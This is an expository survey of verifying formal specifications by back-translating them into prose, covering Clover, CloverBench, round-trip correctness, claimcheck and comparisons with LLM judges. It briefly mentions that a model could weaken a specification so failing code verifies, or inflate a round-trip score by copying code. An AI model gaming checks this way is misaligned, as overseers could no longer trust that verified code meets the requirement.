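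Prose can also lose the requirement that a program finish. Some verifiers prove only that the result is correct *if* the method returns, so a method that loops forever satisfies every postcondition. Ma and colleagues report that Nagini works this way unless the specification also gives a quantity that must shrink at each step, as 443 of their 500 specifications do. The description "Returns the sorted list" fits a specification with or without this condition.

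Solvers are better than prose at finding contradictions. A solver can search for an input that meets the precondition, and if it proves that there is none, someone has to fix the specification, whatever its translation looks like. Dafny will also reject any program that calls `Fare` with an actual age, which gives another warning. Similarly, when Amster and colleagues rewrote contracts without changing their meaning, they discarded any rewrite whose postcondition Dafny could prove false, because the proof that the two versions agreed would then have been worthless. These tests find only outright contradictions. The precondition that the first integer be 0 passes them, so somebody still has to compare the specification with the requirement to find that fault.

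### Three sources of loss

Sometimes meaning is lost because an English sentence is ambiguous, even though it omits nothing. "A key opens every door" can express two different formulas. A translator can distinguish them by always writing "there is one key that opens every door" or "for each door there is a key that opens it", and a rule-based translator can do so reliably.

In other cases the translator summarizes, reducing a restricted swap to "swaps two integers" because that seems to be the point, or corrects a fault without mentioning it. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system for timing requirements that tries to prevent this. Its back-translation is blind and must cover the formula's whole syntax tree without adding information, so that it cannot silently repair a mistake. This requirement does not guarantee a complete translation, but it makes any omission an error that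 a reader can look for by going through the tree.

The third source is the reader, who supplies what the text leaves out. "Account a's balance falls by the amount and account b's rises by it" states both postconditions of the transfer unambiguously, but most people will also assume that the other balances stay the same, because that is how transfers work. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, explain that speakers in conversation normally save effort by leaving out what they expect listeners to infer. Speakers also leave out details they don't care about, and listeners can't tell from the words alone which kind of omission they are dealing with.

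Because of this, a requirement and a back-translation could match word for word and still differ in meaning. If a bank's requirement for a transfer does not mention the other accounts, the reader is expected to understand that they must stay unchanged, but if the postconditions omit them, the program may do anything to them. As with the one-clause sorting specification, translating clause by clause does not help, and the back-translation has to add what the specification leaves free.

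Lost meaning can hide a real defect or raise a false alarm. Suppose the author wants a master key, but the formula only guarantees that each door has a key. If the back-translation is "a key opens every door" and the author reads it as describing a master key, the defect stays hidden. Now suppose the formula does guarantee a master key, but a judge reads the same sentence as saying only that each door has a key. The judge then reports a mismatch that doesn't exist. A false alarm makes someone recheck a correct specification, whereas a hidden defect may lead someone to prove the wrong formula.

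Seeing the requirement seems to make a translator more likely to hide a specification's defects. When Amster and colleagues showed their back-translator the requirement, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications and accepted at least as many of the faithful ones.

### The cost of precision

Prose that keeps all of a specification's meaning can be much longer than prose that leaves some of it out. "A key opens every door" has five words, and the unambiguous door-by-door version above has 17. A specification with several nested conditions can turn into a paragraph that is as hard to follow as the formula.

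Wagner and colleagues argue mathematically that this loss is partly unavoidable. They measure the length of descriptions in bits. A complete formal description takes *H* + *R* bits, where *H* is the minimum needed to single out one output from all the possible ones and *R* is the redundancy of the formal notation. An English description takes at least *σ* + Δ bits, where *σ* is the information the task requires and Δ is the extra length from using a general-purpose language instead of one made for the subject. English can therefore be shorter only if *σ* < *H* + *R* − Δ.

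For example, let *H* = 90, *R* = 10 and Δ = 30, which puts the threshold at 70. A loose request that needs only 40 bits of information could take as few as 70 bits in English, compared with 100 in the formal notation. A description that preserves everything needs all 90 bits of information and takes at least 120 in English.

The argument assumes that the formal notation has little redundancy compared with Δ. Wagner and colleagues consider this plausible for specialised languages but do not prove it for any particular one. The argument also concerns descriptions of finished outputs such as images or programs, so applying it to back-translation means treating the formula itself as the output. Its most important limitation is that it covers only the length of a description and not how difficult the description is to understand. As Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, a formal language takes effort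 to learn, and a shorter text in Dafny does not help a customer who cannot read it.

In the specifications collected by Ma and colleagues, the structured English versions have a median length of 106 lines, and the three kinds of formal version have medians of 100, 107 and 151. Ma and colleagues find the English considerably more readable, but it is not a translation of the formal text, and the two differ in content.

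In one case, a single line fixes an issue in the web framework Django by clearing an object's identifier from memory after a fast deletion. One formal version requires only that the identifier be cleared and that the reported number of deleted rows match the number it was given. Another also requires, among other things, that the program issue exactly one deletion command and leave the object untouched if the database refuses. Two of the English version's thirteen criteria appear in none of the formal versions: the fix must work when a project has renamed the identifier field, and clearing the identifier must not cause another database query.

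Ma and colleagues found this pattern generally. Their English requirements often include obligations to preserve existing behaviour, for instance that notifications still go out after a deletion. One English sentence can state that obligation, but a formal specification first needs a model of the notifications. An accurate back-translation of the shortest Django specification would therefore omit many of the requirements in the English version. A strict judge would dispute the back-translation, even though the specification passed all of Ma and colleagues' checks, including one that it rejects the original bug. Whether that would be a false alarm depends on whether the person who wanted the fix also cared about renamed fields and extra queries.

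Concrete examples can preserve some distinctions with less effort. "For [5,9,9], the answer may be 1 or 2" is easier to understand than a general rule about ties, and any banker would see the problem with "a transfer between accounts 0 and 1 may also empty account 2". But each example covers only one case, and a person or program has to choose an input on which the plausible readings differ.

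## How does Clover cross-check a docstring, a specification and code?

An English version of a specification can lose a clause without anyone noticing, but rebuilding the specification from the docstring, or the program from the specification, may reveal the gap. Clover was the first full system to run all of these comparisons together. Sun and colleagues, at Stanford University and VMware Research, introduced it in 2023 and extended it in 2024. They intended a language model to write a docstring, a specification and code, and Clover to filter out any set whose members disagree. In a shorter account, Sun and colleagues wrote that this replaces a question about correctness with an easier one about consistency.

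### Six checks on one small program

The Clover paper's running example, `maxArray`, has the docstring "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a". Its specification has the precondition `a.Length >= 1` and two postconditions, which require `m >= a[k]` for every position *k* and `m == a[k]` for at least one.

The code takes the first element as its candidate and replaces it whenever a later element is larger. Clover starts with ordinary verification, using Dafny to prove that this code meets the specification. In each of the other five checks, GPT-4 writes one of the three texts from another, and Clover compares the result with the original version of that text.

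| Check | GPT-4 receives | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| verification | nothing | nothing | Dafny proves that the code meets the specification |
| specification → code | specification | code | same outputs on five test inputs |
| docstring → code | docstring | code | same outputs on five test inputs |
| docstring → specification | docstring | specification | Dafny proves the two equivalent |
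| specification → docstring | specification | docstring | GPT-4 compares the two |
| code → docstring | code | docstring | GPT-4 compares the two |

The specification → code check is meant to catch trivial specifications, which contain too little information to rebuild the program. GPT-4 sees the method under the name `foo`, because "maxArray" would reveal the answer. It wrote a loop much like the original, and Clover ran both programs on [1,2,3,4,5], [−1,−2,−3,−4,−5], [0,0,0], [5,10] and [99]. The outputs matched, so the check passed. However, the test is weak because the largest number is at one end of every array. A program that looks only at the two ends would also pass, but it would return 2 for [1,9,2].

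From the docstring, GPT-4 wrote a specification with `a.Length > 0` in place of `a.Length >= 1` and `a[k] <= m` in place of `m >= a[k]`. Clover compares the two specifications using two lemmas, one stating that the preconditions are equivalent and the other that the postconditions are equivalent whenever both preconditions hold. Dafny proved both lemmas. Dafny sometimes fails to prove that specifications with the same meaning are equivalent. For instance, it could not prove this for two ways of writing "this key appears only once in the array".

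The specification → docstring check is a blind back-translation. For maxArray, GPT-4 wrote that the method returns the maximum value, which is at least as large as every element and is itself an element. A separate GPT-4 call, without the first call's context, accepted this as equivalent to the original docstring. The code → docstring check works the same way, except that Clover first inserts the preconditions into the code as `assert` statements. Without them, the code would not show that callers must supply a non-empty array.

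GPT-4 gets up to three tries at producing code or a specification that compiles, with the compiler's error messages as feedback. For docstring checks, it writes three docstrings, and only one has to match the original. Sun and colleagues also ran every check ten times and counted it as passed if any attempt passed. Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks.

Clover handles only single methods without helper functions, and the docstring and specification must each allow only one output for each input. A method that may return any position of the largest item is therefore out of scope. For [5,9,9], two correct programs could return different positions, so the programs would not match when compared on test inputs.

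### CloverBench

To test the system, Sun and colleagues wrote CloverBench, a set of 60 textbook-level programs such as bubble sort and binary search. Each comes in a correct version and four damaged ones:

- The docstring is stronger or weaker than it should be.
- The specification is too weak.
- The specification and docstring are both too weak, in the same way.
- The code and specification have both changed, so that they fit each other but not the docstring.

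Dafny alone would accept all 240 damaged versions, because Sun and colleagues left out changes that it would reject. They also left out changes to all three texts, reasoning that three consistent changes make a different correct program. But a shared misreading of the request can also produce three texts that agree with each other. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover cannot detect an edge case missing from all three. They expect this to be rare and report that it never came up in their experiments, but CloverBench has no examples of it.

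With one attempt per check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, and with ten attempts it accepted 52. It accepted none of the damaged ones in either setting. Most of the wrong rejections came from GPT-4's errors in Dafny syntax. For example, it nearly always left out the clause that lets a method read an array until the compiler reported an error. With CodeLlama-34b, an open model of the time, Clover accepted only 2 of the 60 correct programs. Current models write much better Dafny, so these acceptance rates are out of date. In a smaller trial with Verus, Clover accepted 32 of 41 correct programs with one attempt and 36 with ten, but Sun and colleagues report no damaged versions for Verus.

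### Which checks caught the damage

This table shows how many of the 60 programs each check rejected when it had ten attempts. It uses counts because one of the published percentages misreports 24 out of 60 as 60%. Parentheses mark cases where the damage left the two texts in agreement, so the check should have passed.

| Check | Correct | Docstring changed | Specification weakened | Specification and docstring weakened | Specification and code changed |
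|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verification | (0) | (0) | 0 | 0 | (0) |
| specification → code | (3) | (3) | 16 | 21 | (27) |
| docstring → code | (4) | 37 | (4) | 18 | 55 |
| docstring → specification | (7) | 54 | 60 | (30) | 60 |
| specification → docstring | (0) | 34 | 13 | (4) | 27 |
| code → docstring | (0) | 54 | (0) | 43 | 40 |
| any of the six | 8 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When only the specification is too weak, rebuilding it from the docstring exposes all 60 faults, whereas rebuilding the docstring from the specification exposes 13. Both checks compare the docstring with the specification, but the first relies on a proof and the second on GPT-4's judgment of whether two docstrings match. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 noticed contradictions between docstrings but often missed additions and omissions, and a docstring rebuilt from a weakened specification typically omits something.

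Repeated attempts make a lenient judge accept more faulty specifications. With three docstrings per attempt and ten attempts, each faulty specification has thirty chances to yield a description the judge accepts. The specification → docstring check rejected 24 of the weakened specifications with one attempt and only 13 with ten. Repetition did not have this effect on the proof, because a faithful specification is never equivalent to a weakened one. A weakened specification can pass on another attempt only if GPT-4 happens to make the same mistake.

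Rebuilding the code does not help much either. Given a specification that is too weak, GPT-4 tends to write the program that somebody probably wanted, which matches the original code. As a result, Clover rejected 35 of the 60 weakened specifications, including the one for bubble sort, only because they failed the docstring → specification check.

The results are harder to interpret when the docstring and specification are both too weak. Those two texts agree, and the conflict is between them and the code. The specification → docstring check is therefore right to pass 56 of the 60, but the docstring → specification check wrongly rejects 30 pairs that were meant to match. Either GPT-4 did not write an equivalent specification or Dafny could not prove the equivalence. Prompting GPT-4 for the *strongest* postconditions may have contributed by encouraging it to write more than a weakened docstring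 contains.

These accidental rejections matter because ten of the programs failed no other check. With a better formalizer and prover, all ten could have passed, and Clover would then have accepted ten of the 60 damaged programs. For three of the ten, the same check also rejects the undamaged version, which suggests that the damage did not cause the rejection. Clover's perfect record on this kind of damage thus depended partly on failures that its authors hoped to fix. Another 16 programs failed only the code → docstring check, so Clover relied on the lenient judge alone to reject them.

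### How much does zero out of 60 show?

If Clover accepted 5% of the programs with a given kind of damage, the chance of seeing none accepted in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The result is therefore compatible with a true acceptance rate of nearly 5%. Pooling all 240 damaged programs lowers this upper limit to about 1.2%, but treats four versions of the same program as independent. Clover also rejects eight of the programs even when they are correct, so its rejection of their damaged versions is weak evidence that it detected the damage. Leaving out those eight raises the limit for each kind of damage to about 5.6%.

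Another way to test the result is to calculate how many acceptances there would have been if the checks had failed independently. For programs with both texts weakened, the acceptance rates of the five regeneration checks, in the order of the table, multiply to:

0.65 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.93 × 0.28 ≈ 0.06

That predicts about 3.6 acceptances in 60. On the same assumption, the chance of getting none is about 2%, so the checks seem to have tended to reject programs that other checks accepted. The docstring → specification check rejected about four fifths of the programs that the code → docstring check accepted, but only about two fifths of the others. Some of this was luck, because many of those rejections were accidental.

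For correct programs, the dependence between checks had the opposite effect. With one attempt, Clover accepted 75% of them, more than the 59% expected from multiplying the checks' individual acceptance rates, because hard programs tend to fail several checks at once. Other programs may not show either pattern, and the checks could fail together much more often if one model had written the docstring, specification and code.

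Sun and colleagues also tested something closer to that situation by having GPT-4 write both the code and the specification from each docstring, 20 times per program. For 41 of the 60 programs, at least one result was correct, and Clover accepted a correct result for 39 of these. It accepted none of the roughly 650 wrong results. This is encouraging because the errors were GPT-4's own. But the experiment does not show how many of the wrong results Dafny alone would have rejected. The docstrings were also precise and written by hand, which left little room for misreading them.

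### When should a regeneration check work?

Sun and colleagues also model a single regeneration check mathematically. For the check from docstring to specification, let *x* be the docstring and *y* the specification under test. Given *x*, the language model produces different specifications with different probabilities. Specifications that mean the same are grouped together, and *f*(*x*) is the group that the model is most likely to produce. The check draws one specification from the model and accepts *y* if the two are equivalent.

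The model makes two assumptions:

- *Alignment.* If *x* and *y* really agree, *y* belongs to *f*(*x*) with a probability *c*₁ close to 1. If they disagree, *y* belongs to *f*(*x*) anyway with a probability *c*₀ close to 0.
- *Concentration.* With a probability of at least *p*, also close to 1, the model's outputs are concentrated. For a matching pair, this means that at least a share *l* of them fall in *f*(*x*). For a mismatched pair, it means that no other group gets more than a tiny share *u*.

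A matching pair then passes with a probability of at least *l* · *p* · *c*₁. A mismatched pair passes with a probability of at most

*c*₀ + (1 − *c*₀)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*₀) · *p* · *u*

The first term covers cases where the model's most likely translation is the wrong specification. The second covers cases where its outputs vary too much to predict, and the third covers an unlucky sample.

With the invented values *c*₁ = *p* = 0.95, *l* = 0.3, *c*₀ = 0.02 and *u* = 0.01, a matching pair passes at least 27% of the time and a mismatched pair at most 8%. Allowing ten independent draws and requiring only one success makes the check far more useful. It raises the limit for matching pairs to 88%, but it also doubles the limit on false acceptances to 16%. If *u* is 0.05, ten draws raise the limit on false acceptances to 44%. The theorem assumes a perfect comparison, and a lenient judge has much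 the same effect as a larger *u*.

The theorem also assumes that a docstring agrees with only one group of equivalent specifications. A request such as "remove duplicates" violates this assumption because it has two readings that require different specifications.

The most fragile assumption is that *c*₀ is small, since this depends on where the mismatched pairs come from. People made CloverBench's faulty specifications by hand, so there was no particular reason for them to match GPT-4's most likely translations. But if a model wrote the specification from the same docstring, a wrong specification may well be that model's most likely translation. *c*₀ could then be close to 1, and the check would reproduce the error and accept it. Sun and colleagues do not extend the theorem to all six checks, because the checks are not independent.

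### Errors that nobody planted

MBPP-DFY-50 is a set of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Clover could not handle 17 of them, 15 because they needed helper functions or predicates and two because their docstrings did not determine a single output. It accepted 24 of the other 33 and rejected nine. Sun and colleagues examined the nine and concluded that six were faulty.

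One of the six is supposed to report whether one list occurs inside another. Its only postcondition has the form `true <== (...)`, which holds whatever is in the brackets, so the program verifies even though its last line always sets the result to false. Another program tests for perfect squares. When the answer is false, its postcondition requires only that no square smaller than *n* equals *n*, which is true of every number. Most of the remaining faults are mismatched preconditions, such as a docstring that allows empty arrays and a specification that forbids them.

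Sun and colleagues counted the other three rejections as false alarms, but at least one seems to have been justified. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same programs and found that the specification of number 733 is too weak. The program should return the *first* position of a number in a sorted array. For the array [5,5] and the number 5, the specification also allows position 1 and −2, which is not a valid position. Clover had rejected this program at the docstring → specification check. If that rejection counts as correct, Clover found seven faulty programs and accepted 24 of 26 correct ones.

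Zeng and colleagues also object to number 625, which Clover accepted. It swaps the first and last elements of an array, and they complain that its specification does not require the array's length to stay the same. The omission looks harmless, because a Dafny array cannot change its length.

### Round trips that start from code

Some researchers use the trip from code to prose and back without any specification. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, use it to measure how good a language model is. The model describes a piece of code, then writes new code from its description, and the project's own unit tests determine whether the new code works. If *M* is the step from code to prose and *M*⁻¹ the step back, the score for a piece of code *x* is

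RTC(*x*) = the average of sim(*x̂*, *x*) over descriptions *y* from *M*(*x*) and programs *x̂* from *M*⁻¹(*y*)

where sim is 1 if the new code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

A model can sometimes write the missing code without a description, because the surrounding program makes it obvious. Allamanis and colleagues therefore subtract the score the model gets when the description is just the placeholder "TODO: Implement." and call the difference the *lift*. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, an early version of Gemini Pro scored 34.8% with a lift of 19.6 points, so its score with the placeholder was about 15%.

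Clover has no such baseline, although it would benefit from one. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes wrote the right code from an incomplete docstring or specification, and that a descriptive method signature could reveal the task. If GPT-4 can write the program from the signature alone, passing the specification-to-code check is no evidence that the specification is complete.

Across seven models, the round-trip score correlated closely (*r* = 0.96) with the usual measure, the share of problems a model solves from human-written descriptions. This supports using the score to rank models, but not to decide whether a particular description is accurate. The score depends on both translations, so a low score does not show which one failed. A model could also get a perfect score by copying the code into the description and back, though Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely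 unless someone trains the model on the score.

*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses the translation errors for mutation testing, which measures the quality of a set of tests by introducing small bugs into a program and counting how many the tests detect. The bugs come from having GPT-4o-mini describe a method and then rewrite it from the description. In one example, the original method turns a string into a comment and adds a space after the # sign unless the string begins with one of several listed characters. The description mentions punctuation but not which characters, so the rewritten method checks for different ones.

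They did this ten times for each of 40 methods from real Python projects. Even when the prompt asked for a precise description, only 2% of the new methods were indistinguishable from the originals in the tests. About a third crashed, and 65.5% ran but behaved differently. On CloverBench, the code → docstring check had passed for all 60 correct programs. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4o-mini is a weak model and did not have the rest of the project to work from. The starting methods also contained known bugs, so some of the differences may be repairs. Still, the figures suggest that a prose description can lose far more of a real program than of a textbook exercise, and that a judge comparing docstrings may not detect the loss.

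Hamidi and colleagues used the bugs introduced by round-trip translation as mutants for choosing tests. Suites of four tests chosen this way found about 4.3 times as many real faults as suites of the same size chosen with conventional mutants. The advantage disappeared at around 42 tests. With about 60 tests, suites chosen with conventional mutants found 74.5% of the faults, while those chosen with round-trip mutants never found more than 44.6%. One reason is that many mistranslations fail the same tests. Only about a fifth of them failed a distinct set of tests, compared with 38% of the conventional mutants.

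### What later systems kept

Most successors still compare the requirement, specification and code, but they don't keep all six checks. Amster and colleagues, who later reused CloverBench to test claimcheck, keep a single blind back-translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) replaces Clover's single yes-or-no comparison with a check that each clause on one side has a counterpart on the other, in both directions. This addresses the leniency that let so many weakened specifications through, because a clause omitted from one side leaves a clause on the other unmatched.

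Other systems focus on keeping the three texts aligned while a model writes them. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) introduces CodeNova, which writes a specification from the requirement, checks its coverage, and then keeps it fixed while the model writes and repairs the code. The model therefore can't get a failing program to verify by weakening the specification. The evaluation scores the specification's adequacy separately from the code's validity. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes VeriGen-C, which produces C programs and treats evidence that they match the requirement as part of the same process as the code, the specification and the verifier's feedback.

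Zeng and colleagues make the most direct change to Clover's design. They replace the regenerated code and five test inputs with a second Dafny proof to show that the specification is complete. Their script takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition and has Dafny try to prove that it equals the method's output. Suppose a method returns the larger of *a* and *b*, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least *a*. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the postcondition allows both 1 and 2, so the proof fails. Since Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's specification, the proof in effect succeeds only if the specification allows a single output. Like Clover, their approach therefore does not accommodate specifications that deliberately allow more than one output.

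Only 61.29% of CloverBench's own programs pass this test. The rest may still have correct specifications, because Dafny fails to prove some true statements, but the result shows how much Clover's tests and judgments had accepted without proof.

A specification can match its code exactly and still have nothing to do with the request, so Zeng and colleagues keep the back-translation. Grok-4 puts the specification into prose, and Claude 4 compares it with the original problem. One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. The model wrote a program that returns 2ⁿ⁻¹ for *n* players and a specification that requires that result. The back-translation described a count of possible outcomes, and Claude 4 gave it 5 points out of 100. The verdict was right, but the published explanation for it mentions mountain revenues and a ski resort, which appear in neither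 the problem nor the back-translation. Either Claude 4 received the wrong description or the paper includes the wrong explanation.

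## Does back-translation judge specifications better than showing a model both texts?

When Zeng and colleagues checked the tournament specification, Claude 4 compared two pieces of prose. They could instead have used Claude 4 as a direct judge, skipping the back-translation and showing it the problem and the specification together.

The argument for back-translation is that reading the original request may bias a judge's reading of the specification. After reading "sort a list", a judge may mistake a clause that only requires ordered output for a full description of sorting. A prompt can warn against this, but the model may not follow the warning. Amster and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant context, such as an earlier grade that carried no information, swayed model judges.

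The argument against back-translation is that every translation can lose information. Suppose, hypothetically, that a back-translator preserves the detail that reveals the defect in 95% of defective specifications, and the judge notices it in 95% of those. Together they catch about 90% of the defects, so a judge that compares the original texts directly and catches 91% is better. A bad back-translation can also make a faithful specification look wrong. And a model that reads Dafny as easily as English gains little from a translation.

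### How claimcheck works

claimcheck makes two model calls. One of the earlier boundary cases shows how they work. A method called `remove_front` should return an array `a` without its front element, but its postcondition, `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`, makes the result `c` drop the last element instead.

In the first call, Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the contract, meaning the method's declaration with its preconditions and postconditions. It doesn't receive the requirement or the method's code, since either could reveal the intent. In the second call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the requirement and Haiku's description, but not the contract. Here Haiku wrote that `c` holds everything except the last element, and Sonnet marked the pair as disputed.

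The back-translator's prompt requires it to ignore structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation, so that equivalent formulas get the same description. The judge's prompt lists harmless rewrites for each language and mismatches to look for, such as a wrong constant or a missing condition. An earlier version instructed the judge to be strict and to flag a mismatch when in doubt. The published version instead has the judge decide whether the two texts express the same guarantee.

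The back-translator sees the method's name in the contract, and `remove_front` nearly reveals the requirement. Haiku still described the slice correctly. Clover avoids this risk in one of its checks by renaming the method `foo`.

### The early version

claimcheck began as a hackathon project. Midspiral, a company where two of its authors work, announced it in February 2026. This version checked Dafny lemmas, which are statements that Dafny proves separately from any method. Amster and colleagues tested it on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, including eight lemmas that they had deliberately made wrong.

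With two separate calls, claimcheck gave the right verdict in 104 of 108 cases (96.3%) over three runs. A single prompt that asked one model to describe the lemma before looking at the requirement got 31 of 36 right (86.1%). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was given everything at once and got 25 of 36 right (69.4%), fewer than the 28 it would have got by accepting every pair.

The ranking fits the argument for blindness, but the test was small and the three set-ups differed in other ways. The tool's documentation attributes some of Claude Code's poor performance to its general-purpose system prompt and lack of structured output. Names could also reveal the requirements, as with a lemma called `CounterNonNegative` that accompanied the requirement that a counter's value is never negative.

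### 3,234 examples, a third of them harmlessly rewritten

For their October 2026 paper, Amster and colleagues built a much larger benchmark. Its Dafny examples come from CloverBench, and the others come from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam mathematics competition problems formalized in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

| Language | Untouched | Rewritten, same meaning | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 62 | 118 | 182 |
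| Lean | 293 | 338 | 665 |
| Isabelle | 285 | 325 | 310 |
| Rocq | 185 | 248 | 223 |

Benchmarks of this kind usually contain only untouched pairs and damaged ones, so a judge could get a perfect score by disputing anything that looks edited, without understanding it. The harmless rewrites prevent this. They replace a statement P with "P and true" or "not not P", for example, or merge two Dafny postconditions into one. Dafny and Lean each had to prove every rewrite in its own language equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, Amster and colleagues used only rules of logic that hold for every statement.

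Their measure is macro recall:

macro recall = ½ × (share of faithful specifications accepted + share of defective specifications disputed)

A judge that accepts everything scores 50. A judge that perfectly detects edits but ignores meaning would score 100 without the rewrites, but only 67 to 73 with them, depending on the language.

Each example had an identifier that recorded how it was made, such as `putnam_1962_a1__control__true_and`. The first runs were useless because the test program showed these identifiers to claimcheck's models but not to the direct judge. Amster and colleagues removed the part that revealed how each example was made and ran everything again.

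### Fewer false alarms

This table gives the macro recall with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. "The list" is claimcheck's guidance on harmless rewrites and kinds of mismatch.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Direct judge with the list | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
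| the same without the back-translation | 86.7 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 77.5 |

claimcheck beats the plain direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points. About half of that comes from the list, which a direct judge can use just as well. The fairer comparison is therefore with the direct judge that has the list, and there the lead is 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Most of claimcheck's lead comes from faithful specifications. It accepted 77.8–91.7% of them, depending on the language, while the direct judge with the list accepted 66.5–85.6%. Acceptance rose on the untouched originals as well as the odd-looking rewrites, going from 69.7–91.9% to 78.4–95.2% on the originals.

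Defects are another matter. On Dafny, claimcheck caught slightly more of them than the direct judge with the list (94.5% against 92.3%). In the proof assistants it fell behind, most clearly on Lean, with the 88.4% against 95.9% mentioned earlier. In numbers of examples, the Lean results work out roughly as follows:

| Lean | False alarms (of 631 faithful) | Missed defects (of 665) |
|---|---|---|
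| Direct judge with the list | 186 | 27 |
| claimcheck | 80 | 77 |

claimcheck makes fewer mistakes overall, but it misses nearly three times as many defects. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common defects are and how much a missed one costs. If one specification in ten is defective, then for every 100 specifications claimcheck avoids about 15 false alarms and misses 0.75 more defects. It is the better choice unless a missed defect costs more than about 20 times as much as a false alarm. If half of the specifications are defective, that ratio falls to a little over two. Someone about to spend weeks proving a theorem, or to rely on the proof in a medical device, could easily put the cost of a missed defect above either figure.

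The Dafny results are more relevant to programs, and there claimcheck does better on both counts, but the evidence is weaker. claimcheck corrected 24 of the direct judge's errors and introduced nine new ones, a difference with a p-value of 0.014. This calculation treats the 362 examples as independent, but they are all variants of 62 programs, so the difference is somewhat more likely to be due to chance than the p-value indicates.

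### Is expectation really the problem?

On Lean, the direct judge with the list disputed almost every defect, but it also disputed about 30% of the faithful statements. A model that checks code against requirements can have the same fault, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls over-correction. The original argument for blind back-translation is that reading the requirement first makes a judge too agreeable, so a direct judge should accept too many defective specifications. This judge accepted almost none, so that argument doesn't explain most of claimcheck's lead on this benchmark.

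A better explanation may be that back-translation removes distractions, such as double negations that make a formula look suspicious. When Amster and colleagues showed the judge the specification alongside its English description, it accepted 9.9 to 12.0 percentage points fewer of the faithful statements in the three proof assistants, and 2.8 points fewer in Dafny. Given its overall score on Lean, this judge must also have caught about four to six points more of the defects there. Seeing the formula seems to make the judge more suspicious of faithful and defective statements alike.

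Removing back-translation from this version lowers macro recall by another 2.8 to 6.0 points. The resulting direct judge answers in claimcheck's more detailed format but scores lower than the yes-or-no direct judge with the list, so the answer format can't explain claimcheck's lead. The list also doesn't seem to work as an answer key. When Amster and colleagues removed some of the benchmark's own rewrites from the list, macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points.

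The back-translator's expectations matter, because the judge caught fewer defects when the back-translator had seen the requirement. The judge accepted at least as many faithful specifications, so macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points. It is still better to hide the requirement from the back-translator, since missed defects are the more serious errors.

### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges, keeping Haiku as the back-translator. The claimcheck columns here are for the version that also gives the judge the specification.

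| Judge | Lean, direct with the list | Lean, claimcheck | Dafny, direct with the list | Dafny, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.8 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.6 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

DeepSeek gained 27 points from back-translation on Lean, where its direct verdicts were barely better than chance. It ran with its reasoning mode off because it did not otherwise produce answers in the required format. Gemini gained nothing on Lean or Dafny, and less than a point on Isabelle and Rocq. Using Gemini for the back-translation as well as the judging changed the results by at most 1.1 points.

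A single call to Gemini with the list also beat the best version of claimcheck with Sonnet on all four languages. For someone choosing how to check specifications, a better judge helps more than a back-translation. Amster and colleagues do not report how Gemini performs when it sees only the two English texts, which worked better for Sonnet, so the comparison is not quite complete. But with direct scores of around 95, there isn't much room for improvement on this benchmark.

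### Easy defects and uncertain labels

Part of the reason is that many of the defects are easy to spot. In Isabelle, 92% of the defective statements are just the negation of the correct one, and in Rocq 83% are. Almost any judge notices a negation, so in those two languages the methods differ mostly in how they treat faithful statements. About 45% of the faithful statements there carry one of three trivial wrappers, such as "and true", which people seldom write in real specifications. Dafny and Lean have more varied defects.

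The labels are not equally reliable either. Amster and colleagues have a proof or a logical argument that each rewrite is harmless, but no proof that each altered number or inequality changes the meaning, and occasionally one won't. Some of the Dafny labels also depend on what counts as a mismatch. One altered docstring reads "Assign the second integer to the first integer", while the contract still describes a full swap. The benchmark labels this pair defective, although the contract guarantees everything in the docstring and more.

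Every example is a single contract or theorem short enough to read in one go. A specification spread over many definitions would give the back-translator more chances to leave something out, but it would also be harder for a direct judge to read, so it is unclear which method would lose more accuracy.

### When the round trip lost

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared the two methods and found the opposite. Models translated problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, into Lean, and people labelled the translations. DeepSeek-V3 was the direct judge and also carried out every step of the round trip. LeanScorer, the third method in the table, is the paper's own.

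*Precision* is the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and *recall* is the share of faithful statements that the method accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accepted for every 100 faithful statements in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 100 faithful, 37 defective |
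| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 50 faithful, 4 defective |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 89 faithful, 6 defective |

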